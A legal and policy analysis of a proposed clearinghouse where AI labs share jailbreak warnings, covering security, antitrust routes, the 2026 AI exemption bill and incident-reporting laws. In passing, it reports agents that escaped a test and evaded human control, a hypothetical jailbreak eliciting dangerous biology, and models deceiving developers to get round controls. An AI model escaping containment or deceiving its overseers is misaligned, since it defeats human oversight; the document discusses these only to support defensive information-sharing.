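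**Access logs** record who opened which file and when. They should be stored where the clean team can't edit them, and reviewed by someone who can't read the reports. The clearinghouse can add a few fake reports that nobody has reason to open, so that any access to one is a strong sign of an intruder. Logs can also reveal a report's source, for example if an entry shows that B's engineer answered questions about report 4417. The clearinghouse has to delete those entries on the same day it deletes the link between B and its report.

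**Deletion** is difficult because old copies survive in backups. If every copy is encrypted, the clearinghouse can make them all unreadable by destroying the key. Destroying the key doesn't affect copies that recipients have already decrypted, so their contracts need matching deletion deadlines. If a court asks for a file, the clearinghouse has to suspend its deletion.

**Breach notices** should go out quickly. They should also go to every member, because warning only one lab would identify it as the source. A reasonable rule would be to tell members within 24 hours which flaws the intruder may have seen, even if the investigation has barely begun. EU data protection law separately gives organisations 72 hours to report most personal data breaches to the authorities, which is too slow for warning members about a working attack.

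Suppose an intruder copies B's report on January 16, 2027, three days after the alert went out and before the other labs have finished testing. The clearinghouse should assume that attackers now have the method. It tells all six labs and G that day, and they block long conversations about dangerous biology until their filters pass the tests. The intruder doesn't get B's name, because the clearinghouse stores it in a separate system under a different key.

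## How competition authorities can approve and watch the exchange

The exchange may still be illegal even if it has independent staff and good security. The labs can leave that question to their own lawyers, or the clearinghouse can ask a competition authority or Congress for more certainty. Miller points out that the existing routes differ in how much protection and oversight they bring. They also differ in whom they stop from suing, because a promise from one US agency doesn't bind the other agency, the states or private plaintiffs.

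A clearinghouse needs permission to share warnings, but not to agree on slower development. People mixed up these two requests in the public debate in 2026.

### Relying on the labs' own lawyers

The simplest route is self-assessment, in which a lab's lawyers study the exchange and write down why they think it is lawful, without filing anything with an authority. This can take a few weeks and brings no outside monitoring. It gives the lab no legal protection, although a memo written at the time is useful evidence of what the exchange was for.

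The Frontier Model Forum's members seem to have relied on this route, since neither US agency appears to have published a letter about their agreement. Its weakness is that cautious lawyers approve only what is plainly lawful. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs directly. Start-ups may find this route harder still because they have fewer resources for legal review.

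A clearinghouse lets the labs' lawyers review one set of rules instead of every conversation. But an alert has to go to all six labs at once, so the most cautious legal team may end up deciding what it can contain.

### A letter from the Justice Department

A company that plans something new can describe it to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and ask whether the division would sue. The division answers in a business review letter, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The division considers only proposed conduct, so the procedure suits a new clearinghouse better than a scheme already in operation, like the Forum's.

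Two old letters are close to what an AI clearinghouse would need. In October 2000 the department answered the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that electricity companies fund. EPRI wanted its members to exchange good practice and warnings about weaknesses in their security. The department saw no threat to competition, given these limits:

- The exchange would cover only physical security and cybersecurity.
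- Members would not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation.
- Nobody would recommend for or against a particular manufacturer's products.
- Suppliers would not use the exchange to negotiate with members.

In October 2014 the department answered CyberPoint, a security company planning a platform called TruSTAR, where members would report attacks anonymously and share ways of dealing with them. The department based its answer on the technical nature of the information, the aim of making networks safer, and a ban on sharing competitively sensitive facts such as prices, costs and output.

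Lab B's edited report would meet nearly all these conditions. The ban on discussing future products is especially worth copying, because B's rivals would most like to hear about its unreleased model. The ban on recommending products needs some care, since an alert may have to warn that a whole type of filter fails. The clearinghouse should describe the filter's design and never name a supplier.

The letters are imperfect precedents because the six labs sell similar products to the same customers. Many electricity companies served separate areas, and the victims of a cyberattack need not be rivals.

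A letter also gives limited protection. It states only what the department intends at the time, and the FTC, the states and private plaintiffs can still sue. The department can later change its view. In 2015 it wrote favourably about a new patent policy at the engineering body IEEE, but in 2020 it published a supplement complaining that people had wrongly treated the letter as an endorsement. The request and the reply normally become public. The department does not monitor the conduct afterwards, but the letter covers only what the applicant described, so it stops helping if practice changes.

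Just Security objects that letters often take months, which is too slow for urgent collaboration. That delay rules out requesting a letter for each jailbreak. But a clearinghouse would ask only once, about its intake form, editing rules and list of permitted uses, and could do so before it opened. The agencies can also move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related proposals within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

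Some of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November recommended this route. One thought a letter "well suited to the issue" but wished for more confidence in the current agencies. The Antitrust Division has been hard to predict. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the division this summer without a formal announcement.

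### Registering as joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, does more to limit private lawsuits. Companies that sign a written agreement for joint research have 90 days to tell the Justice Department and the FTC who they are and what they plan to do. A notice then appears in the Federal Register. The venture needs no approval and nobody monitors it, but the partners must report changes in membership.

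Courts must judge such a venture under the rule of reason. If a venture that has filed its notice loses, it pays the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of three times that amount. Both rules also apply under similar state laws. Suppose customers proved that the exchange had cost them $20 million. Filing the notice would cut the damages from $60 million to $20 million, plus interest. If the lawyers put the chance of such a defeat at 2%, the expected cost falls from $1.2 million to $400,000, before interest.

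The act covers joint testing and the collection, exchange and analysis of research information. A clearinghouse that reproduces attacks and tests filters looks like joint research, but one that only forwards reports might not qualify. The act doesn't protect exchanges of information about costs, sales, prices or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them, and it doesn't prevent a court from ordering the venture to stop.

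Just Security considers the act generally unavailable for AI security work, because formal contracts are often a poor fit for fast-moving research. That is a fair objection for urgent, informal exchanges between engineers. But a clearinghouse already has a written contract with its members, so it could file a notice at little extra cost.

### Asking the European Commission

Until 2004, companies could notify the European Commission of an agreement and ask for an exemption. Now they assess their own agreements. If a question is new or unresolved, they can ask the Commission for informal guidance under a notice it revised in 2022. They describe the arrangement, give their own legal analysis and explain why existing guidance doesn't answer the question. The Commission can decline, and it has no fixed deadline.

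A reply doesn't bind national authorities or courts, though it would carry weight with a judge. The Commission can still open a case later if the facts change. In July 2025, it used the procedure for a project on joint purchases of electric equipment for ports and another on joint patent negotiations by carmakers. An exchange of jailbreak warnings in a market with six large suppliers should be at least as novel.

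The Commission can also act quickly in an emergency. In April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to an association of medicine manufacturers that wanted to coordinate supplies for hospitals. The danger to hospitals was public and obvious, but the labs may be the only ones who know about the danger from a jailbreak, so a clearinghouse would do better to apply early than to count on similar speed.

A formal Commission decision that Article 101 doesn't apply would give much stronger protection, because national courts couldn't contradict it. But the Commission can adopt one only on its own initiative, and it appears never to have done so.

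### Letting officials into the room

The US government can go further and supervise competitors while they cooperate. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president or a delegated official invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence. National defence here includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an agreement covering serious biological and cyber flaws might qualify.

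The government must first find that a direct threat to national defence may exist. Officials then chair the meetings that draw up the agreement and keep a full transcript. The agreement takes effect only if the attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds that the companies couldn't reasonably achieve the same aim with less harm to competition. It expires after five years unless the government renews it.

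In return, companies that follow the agreement have a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws. They have to prove that they acted within the agreement, and they lose the defence if their real purpose was to break antitrust law.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for an agreement on medical supplies during the pandemic. It held a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August. Three months is quick for legal protection this strong, but the government was giving the emergency its full attention.

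The oil industry has a longer-running arrangement. A separate US law from the 1970s lets oil companies help the International Energy Agency prepare for supply emergencies, which involves giving it confidential data. Government officials attend their meetings, which are recorded verbatim, and the antitrust agencies monitor the work. Direct competitors have evidently been able to pass sensitive data through an intermediary for decades under this supervision.

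The record-keeping would be a serious problem for AI labs. Participants in a section 708 agreement must keep their minutes, transcripts and communications for five years and open them to the antitrust agencies, while a clearinghouse tries to delete working attacks and contributors' names within months. The government might accept a log that omits the attacks themselves, but the labs would need to settle this before signing. Foreign labs may also hesitate to join a scheme that exists to serve American defence.

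### The exemption for cyber threats

Congress can also exempt conduct from antitrust law altogether. An article in Lawfare suggests doing this for AI safety either by adding safe harbours to existing frameworks or by copying the exemption for cybersecurity.

That exemption is part of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). Congress passed the act 20 months after the 2014 policy statement on cyber threats, which had left companies unsure because it couldn't stop private plaintiffs or the states from suing. Under the act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information or help one another with a threat, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes. They don't need to get permission or file anything. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer.

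Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) explains that the act also shields companies from regulatory penalties when they share threat information with the government. An AI lab could use the act to share warnings about hackers on its network, but it is much less certain that the act covers a jailbreak like lab B's.

In early December 2026 the act was in force under a September stopgap that ran only to December 11. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and it lapsed during a government shutdown. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2025). A law signed on February 3 renewed it until the end of September and covered the period since the original expiry (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). On December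 8 the House introduced another short extension, to March 19, 2027 (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

Most of the delay comes from the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to take over the committee in 2027, which may make a longer renewal easier.

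Computer Weekly found that the act's 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on actual sharing, although industry groups warn that companies would share less without it. The finding suggests that companies used to sharing can continue through a short gap in legal protection, particularly if they expect Congress to fill the gap later. Members of a new clearinghouse would not yet have that habit, so it should write contracts that still work if an exemption disappears.

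### The 2026 bill for AI risks

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create a similar exemption for AI. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it on July 23, 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a House version. Its main clauses would work as follows.

**Covered risks.** The exemption applies to six kinds of risk, which can arise at any stage from development to release:

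1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity one of them controls, steals, distils or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes people to lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health.
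4. AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible to monitor, contain or switch it off.
5. AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Lab B's flaw fits the weapons clause if the help it gives is substantial, and the escape of OpenAI's agents fits the containment clause. The list leaves out many harms that would belong in a general safety scheme, such as self-harm, fraud and bias.

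Two or more organisations outside the federal government could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so labs could lend computers and engineers as well as send reports. They wouldn't have to notify anyone.

**Exclusive purpose.** Participants must act in good faith and solely to address the risk, although an insubstantial part of the action may have other purposes. A safety purpose is easy to show for B's warning but harder to show for distillation, because a lab that blocks copying protects its revenue as well as national security. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Senator Schiff's office, reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A plaintiff could accept this account and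 still argue that the labs blocking the copying mainly wanted to protect their sales.

**Internal controls.** Only recipients have a duty to use information for a covered purpose and to limit other uses. If lab C passed an alert from lab B to its sales team, C would lose the exemption, but B shouldn't lose its protection.

The labs would have to prove that the exemption more likely than not applied, which is the ordinary civil standard. They might therefore have to go through much of a lawsuit, including handing over documents, before a court confirmed that they were exempt.

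This is a problem for anonymous reporting, because if the clearinghouse deletes its link between B and the report, it also deletes some of the evidence that B acted properly. B should keep its dated receipt and a copy of exactly what it sent. The clearinghouse should keep the edited alert, without the contributor's name.

**Conduct that stays illegal.** The sharing clause wouldn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. CISA 2015 has almost the same list, but also excludes customer lists and information about future competitive planning. The bill may omit these deliberately, because labs that fight distillation need to discuss suspicious customers. But this means the bill doesn't expressly rule out exchanging launch dates. B would still have trouble proving that a launch date served only a safety purpose. The clearinghouse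 should exclude both customer lists and future competitive planning in its own rules.

A separate clause of the bill would let labs agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction, but they could then proceed without a reply or a waiting period. The bill requires notice only for these delays and limits, although Senator Schiff's office describes it as a condition for "any coordinated action".

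The government would have to withhold these notices from the public and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Some secrecy makes sense, since a notice might describe an unfixed flaw. But the rule has no time limit and doesn't provide for a redacted version, so customers might never learn that six companies had agreed to hold back a product. The older routes are more open, because research ventures and section 708 agreements appear in the Federal Register.

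The attorney general could seek an injunction against conduct that breaks antitrust law if the labs failed to prove their defence. The attorney general could also seek one against conduct that was honestly meant to reduce risk but was reasonably likely to increase it overall. An example might be a joint delay that gave a less careful developer time to take the lead.

### What the bill would do for a clearinghouse

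The sharing clause would help a clearinghouse considerably. It would cover both members and non-members, and it would apply to private lawsuits and most state antitrust claims, as well as to actions by the FTC and the Justice Department. The table shows how the clause would probably apply to a clearinghouse's activities. Its entries are judgements, because no court has interpreted the bill.

| Activity | Would the exemption cover it? |
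|---|---|
| Sending lab B's alert | Yes, if the flaw could substantially help someone build a biological weapon |
| Sharing lessons from agents that escaped a test | Probably, because the agents avoided human control |
| Matching accounts suspected of distillation for a hostile state | Probably, if the labs can show that security was almost the only purpose |
| Warning about a jailbreak that produces fraud scripts | Probably not |
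| Publishing quarterly totals | Only partly, because the totals include flaws outside the six risks |
| Passing on computing costs or B's expected price rise | No |
| Refusing to admit company G because it competes with members | No, a court could treat it as a boycott |
| Recommending that all labs postpone their launches | Only under the clause on delays, with notice beforehand |

The bill doesn't address several other worries that keep B silent. It creates no privilege, so an injured person's lawyer could still demand B's report. It doesn't stop a regulator from using the report to punish B, and it has no effect on European law. It also doesn't require anonymisation, fair access or independent staff. A closed group of large labs could claim the exemption as easily as a well-run clearinghouse, so the clearinghouse would have to keep its own rules whatever Congress decided.

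The bill has support from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists eight cosponsors besides Latta, and went to the Judiciary Committee. Google supports the bill, along with trade associations, the safety group Encode AI and a body that shares cyber warnings among hospitals. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), Banks presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. That framing probably attracts votes that a bill about safety wouldn't.

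The July bill's sponsors have also tried a faster route. In June, Latta offered a similar exemption in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. That version would have let companies exchange information to coordinate strategies for delays, while the July bill explicitly allows them to make agreements. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the exemption in any form.

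### The dispute over slowing down

By the autumn, the clause on delays mattered more politically than the one on sharing, a shift Stan (2026) traces in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

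On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. According to Stan, the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

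The plaintiffs have to show an agreement. Executives who call for caution in public may just hold the same opinion, and Lehane's remark about working together doesn't reveal what the companies had agreed to do. But the complaint treats Amodei's call for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This matters for a clearinghouse because a lab's lawyers could conclude that asking for legal clarity is dangerous. They can reduce the danger by asking only about the exchange of warnings and explicitly excluding discussion of pace.

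If the case reaches the stage of exchanging evidence, the plaintiffs may also ask for records of contacts between the labs, and a clearinghouse would be an obvious place to look. Minutes showing that nobody discussed launch dates would then be valuable.

Federal officials have been much more receptive to AI labs sharing information than to their agreeing to slow down. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. That month Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the labs' exchange about distillation but said he was open to "creative solutions", Semafor reported in *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He added that his division was monitoring information-sharing in AI.

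Officials were more sceptical when the companies asked for an exemption that would cover a joint slowdown. Law360 reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had doubts in September because the companies were also asking for more safety regulation. In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (business slang for building barriers to keep competitors out), according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

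Critics of corporate power take a similar view. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question to its experts also covered slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to any test that lets agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, because officials could then bring in other social goals. The same expert preferred guidance to legislation because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily. But this means firms can lose guidance they rely on, as they learned when the agencies withdrew their older guidelines in 2023 and 2024.

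These objections are strong against a secret agreement to delay products but weak against sharing jailbreak warnings, so Congress could pass the clause on sharing without the one on delays. The sharing clause would give a clearinghouse nearly everything it needs from the bill. People who want coordinated slowdowns could still argue for them separately, with public notices and government approval. If the clauses stay together, the less popular one on delays may keep both from passing.

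### What to offer an authority in advance

The table compares the routes for a clearinghouse that only shares safety information. The times are rough estimates for setting up the whole scheme, since nobody would use these procedures for each alert.

| Route | What someone files | Likely time | Protection against authorities | Protection against private plaintiffs and US states | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
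| Self-assessment | Nothing | Weeks | None | None | None |
| Business review letter | A full description of the plan | Months, or days in a declared emergency | The Justice Department says it doesn't intend to sue | None | None, but the letter covers only what the applicant described |
| Joint research notice | Names and aims, within 90 days of signing | Weeks | Courts must examine the actual effects | The same, and single instead of triple damages | None, apart from notice of new members |
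| EU informal guidance | A description and a legal analysis | Months, with no deadline | The Commission explains its view but can return to the case | Not binding on European courts; no effect in the US | None |
| Section 708 agreement | A draft agreement, which the government must approve | Three months or more | A defence in court | The same defence | Officials, transcripts and five years of records |
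| CISA 2015 | Nothing | Immediate while in force | Exempt, for cyber threats only | Exempt, with most state laws included | None |
| 2026 bill, sharing clause | Nothing | Unknown, because it isn't law | A defence in court | The same defence | None, but labs must be able to prove their purpose |

A clearinghouse can combine several of these options. It could register as joint research when its members sign the contract, and ask for a Justice Department letter and EU guidance before it opens. A section 708 agreement seems excessive for ordinary warnings, but would be worth preparing for a crisis where labs had to coordinate a response under government supervision.

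Whichever authority it approaches, the clearinghouse will get a quicker and more useful answer if it offers specific conditions. The following would cover most of what authorities have asked for in the past:

1. *A closed list of subjects.* Members may share flaws, attacks, dangerous capabilities, incidents and defences. They may not share prices, costs, output, customer lists, launch dates or plans for future products.
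2. *A sample alert.* The application includes an invented report like lab B's, before and after editing, so that officials can judge the actual practice.
3. *Separate decisions.* Each lab decides alone whether to adopt a fix, block an account or postpone a launch. The clearinghouse never recommends a common date.
4. *No talks about pace.* If labs want to discuss slowing down, they do so elsewhere, under whatever legal authority they can obtain.
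5. *Open meetings.* The authority gets every agenda in advance and can send an official without explaining why. The clearinghouse's lawyer keeps the minutes.
6. *A log for inspectors.* It records the subject of each alert, when it went out, who received it and what they used it for. It leaves out working attacks and contributors' names, so it can survive after the clearinghouse deletes both.
7. *Fair admission.* The authority sees the criteria, the fee formula and every refusal.
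8. *Prompt confession.* If someone shares a forbidden fact, the clearinghouse tells the authority within ten days and explains how it kept the fact from spreading.
9. *An end date.* The clearinghouse applies again after three years, or sooner if two members merge or the market changes substantially.

The conditions on meetings and logs carry some risk for the labs, since an official who finds something illegal may act on it. The authority should agree beforehand to use what it learns only for competition enforcement and not to share technical details with other agencies. Otherwise, B would have reason to fear that the antitrust inspector might pass a safety report to a regulator.

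## What the clearinghouse must report to the public

An official who reads the clearinghouse's log can check how it handled lab B's report, but customers, researchers and rejected applicants can't. They can't easily tell whether six competitors exchanging confidential files are fixing jailbreaks, agreeing on launch dates or hiding embarrassing failures.

Outsiders need to know the clearinghouse's rules, who belongs to it, who pays for it and whom it has refused, so that they can rule out a cartel. They also need to know how many reports came in, how many led to a warning and how many flaws the labs then fixed, which would show whether labs are using the clearinghouse to bury incidents. If 60 reports came in and only 4 warnings went out, the clearinghouse would need to explain why, however fair its rules looked.

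### What similar bodies publish

Two schemes older than the Frontier Model Forum publish figures on the sensitive signals that technology companies share about crime on their services. The Forum's February 2026 update gives no counts.

Lantern helps companies find child sexual abuse online. When one company finds abuse, it can share a signal, such as a web address, account details or the hash of an image, so that the others can check their own services. The Tech Coalition, the industry association that runs Lantern, reports in its *Lantern transparency report 2025* that 31 companies had joined by the end of the year. They shared 983,602 signals in 2025, of which 574,702 were web addresses and only 6,941 were account details. The signals led to action against at least 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content.

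The report also names eight companies, including Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom, that had joined but weren't yet contributing regularly. Naming them is a good way to put pressure on free riders, but it would be dangerous in a clearinghouse with only six labs. If the clearinghouse named four labs that had sent nothing all year, readers would know that every lab report came from the other two.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) keeps a database of hashes of terrorist material and coordinates companies' responses to attacks. GIFCT (2025) reported 408,000 distinct items in the database in 2024 and seven uses of its emergency procedure. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of emergencies doubled to 14 and that seven platforms joined, including Anthropic, but it doesn't update the database figure. GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* reports 39 member companies.

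Critics mostly want to know about mistakes. The Tech Coalition hired BSR, a consultancy, to assess Lantern's effects on human rights. In its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment*, BSR warned that signals lose context as they pass between platforms, so several companies might wrongly shut out the same person. BSR added that smaller companies might be unable to review every signal by hand or track the figures they must report.

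Lantern requires a manual review before any company acts, but its 2025 report doesn't include the number of appeals, wrongful actions or government requests. The report discloses that companies deleted 44,210 signals. Some had probably reached the end of their permitted storage time and others may have broken the sharing rules, but the report doesn't separate the two.

GIFCT's database raises a similar problem, because outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the original was terrorist propaganda or a news report. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called such arrangements "content cartels". According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, a terrorism research centre recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025.

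Even the published numbers need checking. Companies report the results of Lantern signals voluntarily, so the totals are minimums. The Tech Coalition gives the number of accounts as 31,504 in one place and 31,485 in another. Its *2025 Transparency report*, which covers all its work, swaps the totals for web addresses and content. These errors do little harm, but an auditor would have caught them.

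Public reporting is harder for an AI clearinghouse than for either scheme because its contributors report their own failures. Lantern's case studies name Meta, Discord and Roblox, which presumably welcome the credit for catching criminals. Its report can also safely include a category with just three signals from an email provider, but Lab B would not want its failures published in such a small category because readers could identify it.

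### The nuclear industry's private reports

People may be less frank if they expect the public to read what they write. This argument was at issue in an eight-year lawsuit over nuclear safety reports. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private non-profit whose members run America's nuclear plants, investigates safety events at the plants and sends the findings to all its members. It also gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC kept them private. In 1984 a consumer group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

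The trial judge, Jackson (1990), in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, set out the dispute. INPO and the NRC argued that the reports were valuable because staff spoke openly about their own and their colleagues' mistakes, and would stop if the public could read them. The consumer group had three replies:

- Plants already had to file event reports that the NRC made public. These often revealed human error, and INPO and the NRC agreed they were truthful.
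- Staff had more reason to fear their employers than the public, yet INPO didn't hide their identities from their employers.
- The NRC could force the industry to hand over the reports.

Jackson ruled for the NRC without deciding whether staff would become less frank, which he thought no evidence could settle in advance. He found it sufficient that both organisations believed they would, and that INPO would stop sharing information voluntarily, so the NRC would have to fight for what it had been getting freely.

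This reasoning gives a lot of power to whoever threatens to leave. Labs could make the same threat over any statistic that embarrasses them, so the clearinghouse should settle which statistics it will publish before anyone joins.

In 1992 the full appeals court upheld the result by seven votes to four. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the new rule let an agency withhold business information that a company had supplied voluntarily and wouldn't customarily release. For information that a company had to supply, the older and stricter test still applied, so the agency usually had to show that disclosure would make such information harder to get in future or cause the company substantial competitive harm.

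The Supreme Court dropped this distinction in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for individual shops' food-stamp sales. Business information now counts as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* notes that the Court left open whether the promise is necessary, and advises agencies to consider it anyway. CM Trade Law's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* reports that several courts have since decided it isn't. A 2016 amendment also requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, and courts have disagreed about what harm counts for business information.

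If the clearinghouse sends B's alert to a US government testing institute and a journalist requests it, the institute could probably refuse, even though 20 companies have already read the alert. INPO's reports also went to a whole industry, and the U.S. Department of Justice cites an earlier ruling that people can share something in confidence without keeping it completely secret. The clearinghouse should still get a written promise of confidentiality before sending the alert, which would lose its protection if the institute had announced that it publishes what it receives.

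The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, so nobody can use it to demand files from a private clearinghouse. The clearinghouse's own rules must therefore provide for any openness. The nuclear industry's approach seems a sensible starting point. The public could read what had happened at a plant, while the frank discussion of why it had happened stayed private.

### A schedule for publication

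The clearinghouse should publish its rules before it opens and most of its figures once a year. Every figure can mislead readers or help someone do harm, as the table shows.

| What to publish | Who could misuse it | How small numbers could expose a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, members, funding and fee scale, with every change | Members could advertise their membership as proof that their models are safe | The fee scale shows each member's size band, though not its revenue |
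| Number of submissions | Critics could treat a high number as proof of unsafe models, and labs could pad it with trivial reports | If one lab sends most of the reports, the total is close to its own count |
| Number of alerts released | Staff could split one warning into several to look productive | A count by subject may point to the only lab with a certain product |
| Refusals and appeals, with the criterion applied | Competitors could use a refusal to win a company's customers | Readers can easily match a single refusal to a company known to have applied |
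| Time from report to alert | Staff could rush the editing to meet a target | The exact time for one alert helps readers match it to a public event |
| Fixes confirmed | Attackers could look for areas where fixes are slow | If only one lab was late, the labs that were on time can narrow down the suspects |
| Breaches of the limits on use | Lawyers could use it to decide whom to sue | A single breach puts all six labs under suspicion |
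| Audit findings | Intruders could learn where security is weak | A finding about one lab's records identifies it if the auditor visited only that lab |

The disclosure rules for small numbers apply to submissions, alerts and fixes, but not to refusals. The clearinghouse should publish the exact number of refusals, however small, because one unfair exclusion matters as much as ten. It should warn applicants that readers may guess who was refused.

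The clearinghouse should also publish its own errors, which critics say the older schemes fail to do. Reporting how many alerts it had to correct would not expose any lab, and reporting how many times a court or government demanded its files usually would not either.

California's AI law lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in the safety documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The clearinghouse can follow the same rule when it has to remove something from an audit report, as long as the auditor leaves working attacks and contributors' names out of the original report.

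### What labs must already report to governments

Members also have legal duties to report serious incidents, whatever they tell the clearinghouse. California's duty comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
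2. A catastrophic risk leads to harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases a catastrophic risk.

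The first three require actual harm, so they don't cover a near miss. None of the four would cover Lab B's flaw unless someone had used it to do serious harm.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but sets a much shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The details below come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

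The EU's AI Act sets no exact deadline, but developers can follow a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that does.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four kinds of incident above | The same four | Serious harm to people, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. |
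| When the clock starts | The developer discovers the incident | The developer concludes that an incident happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe it | The developer learns that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
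| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests, but officials may pass reports to other agencies | The same, and officials must consider sending reports to the attorney general | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Public summary | Yearly from January 2027, anonymised | Yearly from January 2028, anonymised | Apparently none required |

California's first summary could be very short, because few events meet the definition. If it does describe an incident, readers may be able to identify the developer, because the law covers so few. For example, they could match "a model that deceived its developer" to a news story. The law bars officials from revealing trade secrets or security details, but it doesn't set a minimum number of incidents or companies behind a figure. The clearinghouse should therefore check its own statistics against the state's summaries as well as its past releases.

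These rules may soon change. In September, CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered new safety rules after several incidents with rogue AI, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier. On November 18, the governor set out the state's next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California's choices are likely to affect AI policy well beyond the state, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026).

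### Whether a submission should count as a report

A lab that reports a problem to the clearinghouse also has to report it to three governments. A single report to all four would save work, and both states already allow something similar. They can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

But an authority has to know which company to call, and the clearinghouse is designed not to keep names. If a submission counted as a legal report, either the clearinghouse would have to keep B's name for the government or the government would get an anonymous report it couldn't act on. So a submission shouldn't replace a legal report. The clearinghouse can still save labs some work by asking the same short list of questions as the states: when the incident happened, why it qualifies, what happened in plain words, and whether it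 involved internal use of the model. A lab could then send the authority a copy with its name on it.

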